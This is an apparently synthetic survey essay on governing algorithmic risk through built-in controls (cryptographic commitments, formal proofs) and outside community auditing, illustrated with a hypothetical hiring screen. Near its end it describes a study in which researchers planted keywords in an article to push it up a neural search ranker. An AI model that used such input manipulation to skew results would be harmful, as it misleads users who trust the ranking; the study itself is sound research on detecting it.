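# Technical and community mechanisms for constraining algorithmic risk: controllability, transparency, safety and fairness

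## Algorithmic risk, four goals and two ways of enforcing them

Algorithmic risk is the chance that a system that ranks, scores, decides or acts by computation will harm people or their rights. Such systems sort job applications, set credit limits, flag welfare claims for investigation and choose what appears in a news feed. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and can change it. The affected people, those the system decides about or acts on, usually can't change it, and many never chose to use it. Governments, firms and professional bodies have responded with codes of ethics that repeatedly set the same few goals: systems should be controllable, transparent, safe and fair. There are broadly two ways to hold an operator to those goals. Engineers can build controls into the system, or people outside it can monitor it and put pressure on the operator.

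### One hiring screen, four failures

A hiring screen is software that scores applications so that recruiters need to read only the most promising ones. Amazon scrapped its recruiting tool after it showed bias against women. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) lists this case among the high-profile failures behind companies' growing worry about their algorithms. The tool failed on fairness, the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. The main difficulty is deciding which differences are unjustified. People may agree that a screen for lorry drivers can reject applicants without a licence, but still disagree about which gap between men's and women's results is unfair, because there is more than one mathematical way to define an unfair gap.

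Suppose a retailer receives 20,000 applications for 500 posts and buys screening software that forwards the 2,000 highest scorers to its recruiters. In the second week, the personnel manager notices that experienced people are missing from the forwarded applications. Only the vendor can change the scoring, and by the time it responds ten days later, the retailer has filled the posts. The retailer lacked controllability, which is the ability of an identified person or body to stop, correct or redirect a system in time to affect the outcome. A stop button does not provide controllability if it works only after the last offer has gone out, or if nobody in particular has the authority to press it.

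Transparency means that a specified audience can get information about how a system works or behaves. The definition includes the audience because different people need different information. An applicant who received a rejection email with no explanation wants to know why she was rejected, a recruiter needs to know what a score of 71 means, and an auditor may want the data used to train the software. Publishing the source code would do little to help the applicant.

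The cause is an update that misreads a common date format, so the screen ignores the most recent job on thousands of CVs. Safety means keeping the harm a system causes, through error, misuse or design, below an agreed level. This retailer had never agreed on a level or tested the update against one. Koshiyama and colleagues use the heading "robustness" to mean that a system is safe and hard to tamper with. Safety in the wider sense also covers harm from a screen that works as its designers intended but was designed to do the wrong thing.

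A system can meet one of these goals and miss another. The date error might affect men and women equally, which would make the screen unsafe but not unfair to either group. The goals can also conflict. Koshiyama and colleagues note that lowering a measure of bias may reduce accuracy, that a more explainable model may perform worse or leak more private data, and that stronger privacy can affect how auditors assess a system's adverse impacts. For example, if the retailer deletes every record of applicants' sex to protect their privacy, it also loses the simplest way to find out whether the screen favours men.

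### Why the codes agree, and why agreement is not enough

Transparency, safety and fairness are also the most common principles in published codes, according to *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022), which draws on several reviews of ethical guidelines. The paper groups each of the three with near-synonyms such as "explainability" or "non-discrimination". Controllability is not listed by name, and the closest principles in the rest of the list are accountability, autonomy and "human-centeredness".

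Part of the explanation lies in medical ethics. Corrêa and colleagues cite a comparison by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors, which found that the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) recur in AI ethics with new interpretations. Safety comes fairly directly from avoiding harm and fairness from justice, while controllability is somewhat related to autonomy. Transparency has no obvious source among the four, but outsiders can hardly check whether the other goals are met without information, which may be enough to explain its popularity.

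A less flattering explanation is that goals this general are easy to endorse. Governmental institutions and private corporations together produced 48% of the normative documents that Corrêa and colleagues describe. They also quote Anna Jobin and her co-authors on the suspicion that companies use nonbinding codes to turn a social problem into a technical one, or to escape regulation altogether.

The little direct evidence on whether codes of ethics change behaviour is discouraging. In a controlled study that Corrêa and colleagues report, McNamara and co-authors gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers moral dilemmas from software work. They found no evidence that the code of ethics of a professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery, influenced the answers. The dilemmas were hypothetical and nobody stood to lose a job over them, so the study is weak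 evidence about codes that carry penalties. Most codes, however, carry no penalties. A doctor who breaks professional rules can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software developer generally needs no licence. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that ethical guidelines need to be backed by regulation.

### The two mechanisms

A technical mechanism is a control built into the system or its interface, such as a constraint, a filter, a log, a stop function or a mathematical proof about what the software can do. A community mechanism is oversight by people outside the operator, who find faults and press for change through reports, publicity, audits, refusal or legal action. These people may never have met, and they include users, rejected applicants, journalists, campaign groups and independent auditors. Either kind of mechanism can serve any of the four goals, as the retailer's screen illustrates.

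| Goal | A control built into the screen | Pressure from outside the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | A switch that lets the personnel manager suspend scoring | Applicants boycott the retailer until it withdraws the screen |
| Transparency | A line in each rejection naming what lowered the score | Rejected applicants pool their results and work out the pattern |
| Safety | A test that blocks any update which shifts too many scores on old CVs | Applicants tell a journalist that the screen is ignoring their latest jobs |
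| Fairness | A limit on the gap between men's and women's pass rates | An auditor submits matched CVs and publishes what happens |

Every entry in the middle column depends on someone having specified in advance what the screen must or must not do, precisely enough for a computer to check. The outsiders in the right-hand column need no such specification and can object to a harm that no engineer foresaw, but only if they notice it and have some power over the operator.

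A recruiter whom the retailer employs to double-check the screen's rejections does not fit neatly into the table. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) gives the human two functions, which are to catch and correct misbehaviour and to bear the consequences when the system does harm. One of his examples is a credit-scoring system that turns down an adult because of a typing error in the age field, which a person might spot from the applicant's photograph. The recruiter could similarly catch the misread dates, but works for the operator and so provides human oversight without being a community mechanism.

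Rahwan argues that such a person is enough only where everybody wants the same thing, as passengers on a plane all want it to land safely. Where a system has wide effects, society has to settle which values to trade against each other, and who gains and who loses. He calls this arrangement "society in the loop" and models it on the relation between citizens and a government. On this argument, people could still have a grievance even if a control worked perfectly. An engineer can enforce a limit on the gap between men's and women's pass rates, but engineering expertise does not settle what the limit should be. Rahwan is less specific about how a society would reach agreement, and his paper reports no trial of the proposal.

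### Where the pairing comes from

The pairing of these four goals with technology and community comes from Chinese political science. In a 2022 article on the ethical principles of algorithmic risk, Meng Tianguang and Li Zhenzhen derived the goals from two dimensions. Wu (2024), in *Research on Ethical Risks of Algorithms in the Big Data Environment*, describes these as value, which runs between power and rights, and path, which runs between technology and community. Wu's English text uses "security" instead of "safety"; Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both.

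In a later article, *算法政治* ("Politics of Algorithms"), Meng and Wu Peilin (孟 and 吴, 2024) describe learning algorithms as more autonomous, more hidden and wider in reach than the tools governments used before, and therefore as the source of a new "technical power". On that view it is natural to set power against rights, since some people hold the power to score and sort, and the people they score and sort have claims against them. The article also names two basic routes for controlling algorithms, but calls them technical design and institutional design. "Institution" is broader than "community" because it covers courts, agencies and purchasing rules as well as the users and affected people who monitor algorithms.

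Western scholars had made similar distinctions earlier. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that four things regulate behaviour, namely law, markets, social norms and code, by which he meant software or technical architecture in general. Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, treat his slogan "code is law" as a direct forerunner of their field. All four could constrain a recruiter who dislikes hiring anyone over fifty. The law threatens a penalty, competitors hire the good candidates the recruiter rejects, and colleagues disapprove. An application form that leaves out birth dates makes the prejudice harder to act on, and it is the only one of the four that works even if the recruiter doesn't know or care about it.

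Technical mechanisms use what Lessig calls code to constrain the operator's own system. Community mechanisms work largely through norms and markets, by shaming operators or refusing to deal with them, and sometimes through the courts. Market pressure is weaker than it looks for many affected people. An applicant who resents the screen can't take business away from its vendor, because the vendor's customer is the retailer.

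Katzenbach and Ulbricht trace "algorithmic governance" as a developed concept to 2013 research on Wikipedia by Müller-Birn, Dobusch and Herbsleb, who contrasted it with "social governance". Wikipedia's volunteers work out rules on discussion pages, and software robots apply some of those rules automatically. Both forms of governance regulate human editors, whereas Meng and Li use a related contrast to ask what regulates the algorithms themselves.

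### What law does

Law sets the standards that technical and community mechanisms enforce, although Lessig lists it alongside code. Rahwan uses the example of a speed limit. Regulators could end road accidents by setting the limit at zero, but they instead look for a balance between safety and the usefulness of driving that society can accept. Some drivers will obey the limit simply because it is the law. For the rest, something has to detect or prevent speeding, such as a limiter in the engine or a resident who reports a van that repeatedly speeds.

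Legislators are in the same position with the hiring screen. They can require the retailer to build in a log or a stop function. They can strengthen outsiders by giving applicants a right to reasons, auditors a right of access, or campaign groups standing to sue. They can also set the standard that everybody checks against, such as how much harm is too much. Without any of these measures, a ban on unfair screens constrains the retailer about as much as a code of ethics would, apart from the threat of a penalty if somebody happens to find out.

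A case from the Netherlands shows law and outside pressure working together. From 2014 to 2020, the Dutch government used a system called SyRI to score people's risk of welfare fraud. As Meng and Wu Peilin recount, the government refused to disclose the system's details, civil society groups sued, and a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using SyRI on human rights grounds. Stopping SyRI took both the groups' persistence in pursuing a complaint and a legal standard that the court could enforce against the government. Because the state itself operated the system, it is hard to see who else would have started the process.

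Gu and Guo (顾 and 郭, 2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* ("The Public Governance of Algorithmic Bias"), divide the field differently, into administrative, market and community mechanisms. They judge the efforts of government, business and society against bias so far to be limited in breadth, depth and staying power, and they want the three mechanisms to complement one another. Their advice to government, however, is close to the view of law set out above. They want it to rely less on administrative orders alone and do more "meta-governance", which means arranging the conditions under which the other mechanisms work.

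### Governing algorithms and governing by algorithms

The phrase "algorithmic governance" tends to blur the distinction between governance by algorithms and governance of algorithms, which Meng and Wu Peilin call the two basic questions of the field. Governance by algorithms concerns how political actors use computation to get what they want. The Dutch government did this when it scored its citizens with SyRI, as did some 60 American police departments with PredPol, a program for predicting crime. Governance of algorithms concerns how governments, companies, organisations and the public deal with the ethical problems and risks that follow, as the campaigners and the court did when they stopped SyRI. Controllability, transparency, safety and fairness are goals for the governance of algorithms.

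Meng and Wu Peilin cite a 2022 report by the Data Justice Lab, a research group, which counted 61 government projects using automated decision systems that authorities in the United States, Australia, Canada and elsewhere had cancelled or suspended. The reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, public criticism and lawsuits. These cases show that operators sometimes back down, but they cannot give a success rate for outside pressure because the count does not include comparable systems that continued undisturbed.

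In practice the two kinds of governance overlap, because a technical mechanism is usually an algorithm too. For example, a filter that caps the gap between men's and women's pass rates uses computation to govern the hiring screen. People choose the cap and can switch the filter off, and an error in the filter could exclude qualified people, just as an error in the screen could.

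## Technical mechanisms: what design can and cannot bind

Every technical mechanism, or built-in control, needs a specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do that is exact enough to check. It also needs software or hardware that enforces the specification, pushes the system towards it or records departures from it. A retailer's promise of "fair hiring" is too vague to be a specification. A staff rule against looking up applicants' photographs is exact enough, but it is a policy rather than a technical mechanism because nothing in the screening software acts on it.

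### Five kinds of control

Controls differ in how firmly they bind and in whom they bind. The retailer's hiring screen could have all five of the main kinds.

| Kind | Example on the hiring screen | What it guarantees | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The scoring model has no access to the field for applicants' sex | The forbidden step never happens while the code runs as written | Users, recruiters and the model itself |
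| Training objective | In training, the model loses points for a gap between men's and women's scores | A tendency, on applications like those in the training data | The model only |
| Filter on input or output | A check holds back CVs that contain hidden text | It stops the patterns it recognises | Careless people; a determined applicant can look for a trick it misses |
| Log or monitor | The software records every score and sends an alert when scores shift | Evidence afterwards, and perhaps a warning in time | The operator's staff, and the operator too if somebody else holds a copy |
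| Proof | Mathematics shows that no CV below a given size can crash the software | The property holds for every input the proof covers | Everyone, including skilled attackers, under the conditions the proof assumes |

A hard constraint can be completely reliable and still achieve little. Zhang (2023), in *Publicity of Algorithms and Its Realization in Algorithmic Governance*, notes that a model with no access to race can still infer it from home addresses where people of the same race live close together. The hiring screen could similarly infer an applicant's sex from career breaks. A stop function is also a hard constraint, although a person has to trigger it.

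Training objectives are the weakest constraint. Engineers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to do better on a numerical target, and they can add a penalty for behaviour they dislike. The penalty discourages that behaviour on average but guarantees nothing to an individual applicant. Engineers still use penalties because penalties can shape behaviour that nobody knows how to specify in a rule.

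None of these controls binds the operator by itself, because the retailer can edit the constraint, retrain the model, loosen the filter, delete the log or run a version of the software that the proof doesn't cover. A control can bind the operator only if outsiders can tell whether it is in force.

### Proving consistency without revealing the rule

A tax authority has good reason to hide how it picks returns for audit, since tax cheats who knew the warning signs would avoid them. But a taxpayer facing an audit may reasonably wonder whether the rule or an official selected her. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how the authority could reassure her without revealing the rule.

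In their scheme, the tax authority would use two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It is a short string, typically 128 or 256 bytes, calculated from a file of any size and an opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the string or feasibly find a different file that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about hidden information is true without disclosing anything else. For example, a sales contractor could prove that she has paid enough tax while keeping her prices secret.

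1. Before any returns arrive, the authority publishes a commitment to its selection software, for example in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
2. For each return, it publishes a commitment to the data it used and another to the decision it reached.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed data, produces the committed decision.
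4. Anyone can check the proof, and can check that the same software commitment accompanies every taxpayer's decision.
5. If a taxpayer sues, a court can order the authority to hand over the software, the data and the opening keys, and can confirm that they match the published commitments.

Let *f* be the selection rule, *x* the data from one return and *y* the decision. The authority publishes A = Com(*f*), B = Com(*x*) and C = Com(*y*), where Com is the commitment function. The proof shows that *y* = *f*(*x*) without revealing *f*, *x* or *y*.

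The authority can then no longer audit somebody on a whim and blame the software. It also cannot replace a discriminatory rule with a neutral one after a complaint. It can still refuse to open a commitment, and observers would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer might then punish the authority and presume that the withheld information would count against it, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence. The cryptography therefore needs a court or regulator to enforce it.

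Their worked example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants about 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The department divides applicants into six regional groups, puts each group in random order and takes a calculated number from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners may face reprisals from people who think a win shows that they secretly work for the United States. Programming errors also produced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

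Publishing the code would not settle these doubts, because the program appears to take random numbers from the computer's operating system and so would pick different winners on every run. Publishing the applications would expose people who don't want others to know they applied. Kroll and colleagues would instead have the software derive all its random numbers from one recorded starting value, called the seed, so that a rerun gives the same winners. To stop anyone choosing a convenient seed, they suggest combining the result of a public draw, a value the department fixed earlier, and data from each application. In one case of insider tampering, an employee of an American lottery association installed software on the system that controlled the draw, used it to buy winning tickets, and received a ten-year sentence for fraud.

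The scheme does not show that the applications are genuine. The department could add entries for people who do not exist and give any places those entries win to its favourites. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that methods from secure electronic voting could solve it. Their lottery redesign is a proposal, and the article reports no trial. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies similar tools to government access to encrypted data, where the rules for access may be secret. It adds a blockchain, a shared record that prevents officials from back-dating entries.

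Even a flawless version of the scheme would not show whether the rule is just. A tax authority could commit to auditing everyone born abroad, apply that rule without exception and pass every check. Kroll and colleagues call the property the scheme establishes "procedural regularity" and state that it does not make a rule good policy.

The same proofs can cover some substantive properties. A lender could, for example, have its software calculate an applicant's credit score twice, changing only the recorded sex, and prove that the score stays the same. But a model that penalised career breaks would pass this test, because changing the entry for sex does not remove the career break.

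### How far formal proof now reaches

A court that opens the authority's commitment must still establish that the code follows the stated rule. Even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour by reading it, and testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a given property on every input the proof covers. In 2017 Kroll and colleagues described complete verification as expensive and largely confined to specialists, but they expected the cost to fall steeply over the coming decades.

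Language models have already reduced the effort that formal software verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs apply to compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor runs.

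The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause a failure. The researchers converted these tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test can show only that none of the inputs it tried caused a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check at any of 239 entry points. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

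No person could review all the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but nobody needs to. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. A model that writes an invalid proof has to try again.

Proofs now also cover more demanding properties than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified software that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging service Signal. The agents proved properties including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. If those lines contain a mistake, the checker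 can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### The argument that design is enough

These results make it tempting to think that good engineering could enforce ethical principles without help from outsiders. The argument for that conclusion needs four premises:

1. Engineers can write the principle as a specification.
2. The system meets the specification.
3. The conditions of use match those the engineers assumed.
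4. The operator keeps the control on.

If all four hold, the system will respect the principle, but a failure in any one of them breaks the argument.

### Writing the principle as a specification

Formal proof is well suited to ruling out crashes because people largely agree on what counts as a crash. The hiring screen misread dates without crashing. This is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An engineer could specify how the screen should read each date format and prove that it does so, but only after realising that the rule needed to be written down.

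Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services and so benefits from this view. But the Signal project supports it, since agents wrote the proofs autonomously while a person guided how the specifications were written.

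Fairness is hard to specify. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five errors that engineers make when they abstract a technical problem from its social setting. One is the "formalism trap", the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a concept like fairness. People also judge fairness by procedure and context, and they continue to argue about it, so a formula can record the outcome of that argument but cannot settle it.

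Selbst and colleagues also warn of a "solutionism trap", in which engineers fail to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. The retailer cannot learn from a hiring screen's specification, however precise, that it would do better without the screen. This premise is therefore sound for properties such as memory safety and for rules that a legislature has already made exact, like the visa lottery's formula, but weak for broad principles.

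### Meeting the specification

Formal proof has greatly strengthened the second premise for conventional software. It does less for a scoring model that has learned its rule from past applications. Kroll and colleagues note that the source code of such a system shows the learning method but not the resulting rule. An engineer could prove that the program running the model never crashes and still not know which applicants the model scores higher.

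Developers therefore rely heavily on tests, and an operator can design a system to do well on them. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which wrote engine software to defeat emissions tests. Its cars met the standard in the laboratory but polluted more on the road.

Engineers can get firmer guarantees by placing the learned model inside a conventional program. Even if they cannot prove that the model scores people fairly, they can prove that the surrounding program forwards exactly 2,000 applications, or sends every CV with an unreadable date to a recruiter.

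### Matching the conditions of use

The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processor designs. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) writes that x86 designs are much more widely used and notably harder to model. Leip also announces a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, so engineers are already extending this kind of proof to x86.

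Social conditions are much harder to model. Selbst and colleagues describe a "portability trap", in which people reuse a system in a setting it wasn't designed for. A screen trained on warehouse applications may misjudge applicants for management jobs. In the "framing trap", engineers check the software but leave out the people and institutions around it. The retailer's screen might pass men and women at equal rates, and the retailer might still hire few women because recruiters choose men from the shortlist.

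A system can also change the conditions in which it operates, which Selbst and colleagues call the "ripple effect trap". *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance* (Zhang and Li, 2026) illustrates this with predictive policing. If the software wrongly marks a district as high-risk, police send more patrols there and make more arrests. Those arrests enter the training data and appear to confirm the prediction. Zhang and Li describe how this can happen but do not measure how often.

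A related problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kroll and colleagues apply it to credit scoring, where lenders estimate risk from indirect signs and consumers have reason to change whichever signs are easiest to alter. If the hiring screen scores certain phrases highly, applicants will soon learn to include them. The software will still meet its specification, but the phrases will no longer distinguish good applicants from those who know which phrases to use.

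### Keeping the control on

Controls can lapse without anyone intending harm. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before polling places can use it. Kroll and colleagues report that, in many cases, uncertified updates replaced the certified version because of pressure to add functions or fix bugs.

Commercial incentives add to the problem. Public bodies often lack the expertise to develop their own systems, so they buy them from companies that may also run them. Zhang argues that these companies know far more than the officials who supervise them and can put profit ahead of the public interest. Officials may accept this arrangement partly because they can blame the software for bad decisions. The vendor of the hiring screen faces similar pressure, because the retailer pays for quick shortlists and a safeguard that delays them may cost the vendor sales.

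Published commitments would expose a change of software, because the new version would not match the old commitment, but they would not prevent the change. Someone outside the operator would still have to notice the mismatch and have the power to act on it, and relying on design alone was meant to make such a person unnecessary.

### Technical defects or political choices?

*Before Ethical Thoughts* (Xu, 2026) argues that critics expect too much of machine learning. Xu, a philosopher at Wuhan University, regards bias, opacity and dependence on data as "innate" technical defects that cause ethical harm without being ethical failures themselves. A model cannot learn without assumptions that give some features more weight than others, so every model is biased in this statistical sense. Xu thinks people should treat such defects as technical problems first. Since engineers cannot currently remove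 them, he would limit their effects by enclosing the system, that is, restricting where it operates, what inputs it accepts and what outputs it can give. Under this approach, the retailer might let the screen suggest an order for reading applications but not let it reject anyone.

Xu is right that engineers cannot remove every statistical bias, but any particular unfair result may still be avoidable. The sources of bias he lists include poor data and developers' preferences, and people can at least partly correct both. He also counts trade secrecy among the causes of opacity, but companies choose whether to keep their models secret.

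Zhang starts from the philosopher Langdon Winner's argument that technologies have political properties. A design can favour some groups even if nobody intends it to, and one that puts efficiency first may simply reproduce existing inequality more efficiently. Zhang therefore wants the public to take part in every stage of design, from deciding whether a problem needs an algorithm, through choosing goals and labelling data, to revising the system after use.

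The disagreement depends largely on whether the designers had a workable alternative. The misread dates were a defect that the vendor's engineers could fix without consulting anybody. Training the screen to predict managers' ratings rather than how long employees stay means choosing one idea of a good employee over another, and engineers have no special authority to make that choice.

Participation has its own difficulties. Zhang cites citizens' juries in Britain and talks in Shanghai where food-delivery riders put their demands about the algorithms that direct their work. He considers both effective but gives no measurements of their results, and he concedes that technical complexity could make broad participation in design a fantasy. In their later article, Zhang and Li go further, calling for democratic control over the design, deployment and use of government algorithms that distribute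 resources or benefits. They leave open how ordinary people would acquire the skills to take part, and how those who do not know that an algorithm affects them would be heard.

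## Community mechanisms: how users and affected people exert oversight

People cannot object to the result if they do not know that an algorithm has judged them. A community's power over a system's operator therefore depends on both what its members can find out about the system and what they can do about it. "Community" here covers four groups whose positions differ greatly.

Users interact with a system directly and can usually experiment with it. Someone who dislikes how a social network crops her photograph can upload another and compare. Affected people who are not users tend to get one result, with no chance to try again. The retailer's applicants are in this position, because recruiters use the hiring screen and applicants only receive its result. Organised groups, such as unions, campaign groups and small-business associations, can collect many people's results, hire a lawyer and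 continue after individual members lose interest. Professional bodies, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, have technical knowledge and can set standards, but many of their members work for operators.

### When a community can govern

The economists Bowles and Gintis (2002), in *Social Capital and Community Governance*, treat interactions within small groups as a third way of governing economic life, alongside markets and the state. They define a community by its members' connections rather than their affection for one another. Members deal with each other directly, frequently and in several roles, as neighbours and workmates do.

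Bowles and Gintis give the example of a Japanese cooperative of seven shrimp boats whose crews share income and costs. The boats unload at the same time, so each crew can see what the others caught. An outside inspector would find that information harder to get. The crews also expect to meet again, which gives them a reason to behave well.

Communities also rely on members who will punish cheats at their own expense. Bowles and Gintis report an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which members of four-person groups could keep their money or pay some into a common pot that benefited everyone. When players could not punish each other, contributions fell from round to round. When they could pay to penalise those who gave little, groups that stayed together came close to full cooperation.

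顾 and 郭 apply this theory to algorithmic bias and, drawing on Bowles's later work, give three conditions under which communities fail to govern:

1. The group is large, so trust thins out and more people leave the work to others.
2. The members differ greatly, for example in wealth or ethnic identity, so they are less willing to help each other.
3. The group has weak power to sanction, because it cannot force members to comply and some of them feel no shame when it criticises them.

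The evidence for the second condition is mixed. In a study of Chicago neighbourhoods that Bowles and Gintis cite, ethnic diversity predicted whether residents would step in to keep order much less strongly than poverty and residential turnover did. Another study they cite found that people in racially and ethnically diverse American localities took less part in community organisations. Bowles and Gintis worry more about communities whose members are too alike and treat outsiders badly. A mixed group also has an advantage in overseeing algorithms, because people with different backgrounds notice different faults.

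The retailer's 20,000 applicants barely count as a community by this definition. They are strangers competing for the same 500 posts, and many will never apply again. The theory also mainly explains how members discipline one another, whereas the applicants need to discipline an outside company, whose directors may never hear the kind of gossip that would shame a fisherman.

An industry association fits the theory better, because the operators are members and have to deal with each other repeatedly. Yet 顾 and 郭 judge that these associations have failed too. They blame large and varied memberships, and they find that associations mostly write ethical principles and have few other ways to constrain their members. Bowles and Gintis see community governance as a complement to government for a similar reason. They argue that the Chicago residents could hardly have reduced crime without police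 to call.

### Five steps from a harm to a remedy

Outsiders can correct a system only if they notice a harm, trace it to the system, collect enough cases to show a pattern, publicise the pattern and compel the operator to respond. They could fail at any of these steps.

| Step | What the applicants must do | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realise that a rejection was a mistake | The screen rejects 18,000 of 20,000 people, so rejection seems normal |
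| Attribute | Trace the mistake to the screen | The email does not mention software, and a recruiter could have made the decision |
| Aggregate | Combine enough results to show a pattern | Applicants do not know each other, and only the retailer has the full list |
| Publicise | Interest other applicants, journalists or a regulator | A small statistical gap makes a dull story |
| Compel | Give the retailer a reason to change the screen | Applicants have no contract with the vendor and may lack the money to sue |

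Unequal error rates are hard to detect by pooling a small number of people's results. Suppose the screen wrongly rejects 6% of women and 3% of men. A wrongly rejected woman knows only her own result, which would look the same if the rates were equal. Even if fifty women and fifty men compared notes, they would expect about three wrong rejections among the women and one or two among the men, a difference that chance could easily produce.

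Statisticians usually plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of wrongful rejection. With rates of 0.06 and 0.03, n comes to about 745 per group, or 1,490 people in all. That is roughly one in thirteen of the retailer's applicants, and most of them would have nothing to complain about. The organisers would also have to establish which rejections were wrong.

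Organisers would need far fewer people if they knew the make-up of the applicant pool. If half the applicants were women, a gap of this size would make women about two-thirds of those wrongly rejected. About 70 valid complaints would then be enough to detect the gap with the same power. This works only if wrongly rejected men and women are equally likely to complain. If women were twice as likely to complain as men, they would make up two-thirds of the complaints even if the screen treated both groups identically.

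The retailer does not have this problem. It can pick 1,490 applications at random and have people recheck them. An independent auditor with access to the files could do the same.

### What users notice and what they miss

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) introduced that term for the way ordinary users find and investigate harmful behaviour in the systems they use. The paper uses "audit" for both informal testing and structured examinations. Its exploratory study compares four cases, two of which concern Twitter's automatic cropping of photographs. In the third, small businesses suspected Yelp's review filter of penalising firms that did not advertise, and in the fourth, Booking.com users noticed that their hotel ratings did not match what they expected.

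The best-known case began when a white researcher posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague and Twitter's preview cropped out the colleague. Other users uploaded test images, built on each other's findings and posted counter-evidence. Twitter said it had tested the cropping system for bias before using it. According to Shen and colleagues, those tests failed because users interacted with the system in ways Twitter's team had not anticipated.

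The study divides user-led audits into four phases: starting the inquiry, raising awareness, forming and testing hypotheses, and ideally some remedy, though some audits end before reaching one. Publicity can come before anyone has established a pattern because it recruits the people who do the testing. The study's four prominent cases cannot show how often users succeed, since it could not include harms that nobody noticed or discussed.

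Developers can miss faults that are obvious to people with the right background. Shen and colleagues cite a product team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts*, found more subtle examples with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i. In four one-hour workshops in March 2025, the educators discussed teaching materials made with generative AI and sketched tools for checking them. Participants pointed out that a maths puzzle about friends picking pineapples could offend, because pineapples are associated with the colonisation of Hawai'i. One teacher had noticed ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about the demigod Maui.

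Half of the educators said they had encountered biased output in their work. That figure may not apply to other teachers, since the sample was small and each workshop opened with a presentation that covered AI bias. The examples are stronger evidence, because a general-purpose test would probably have missed them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that auditing should be a community process rather than a task for isolated individuals. The educators wanted, for instance, a tool that traces a source's genealogy, a central concern in Hawaiian culture. The workshops produced designs for such tools but did not test whether the tools would catch more errors.

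Users can also overlook a fault in front of them. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in which 21 people examined a search engine built on Wikipedia articles. Participants first used a crude ranking method that matched keywords, then a neural model that took account of meaning. For the last task, the researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an article about Helen Keaney. A search for the painkiller Tylenol then placed her biography in the top five results, up from its usual 17th place.

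Participants at first accepted the results as genuine and became suspicious only after the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust participants had developed in the neural model during earlier tasks. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order and there was no comparison group. Some participants may have had no reason to expect sabotage. Under either explanation, the finding is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a system works.

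People also disagree about what counts as a fault. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which are programs that make choices and act on someone's behalf. A language model played characters who differed in race, gender identity or politics, with 20 characters per group, and made everyday choices as each character. The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed to a statistically significant degree. Because they searched for such cases and regenerated scenarios that showed no gap, the number does not indicate how common the bias is.

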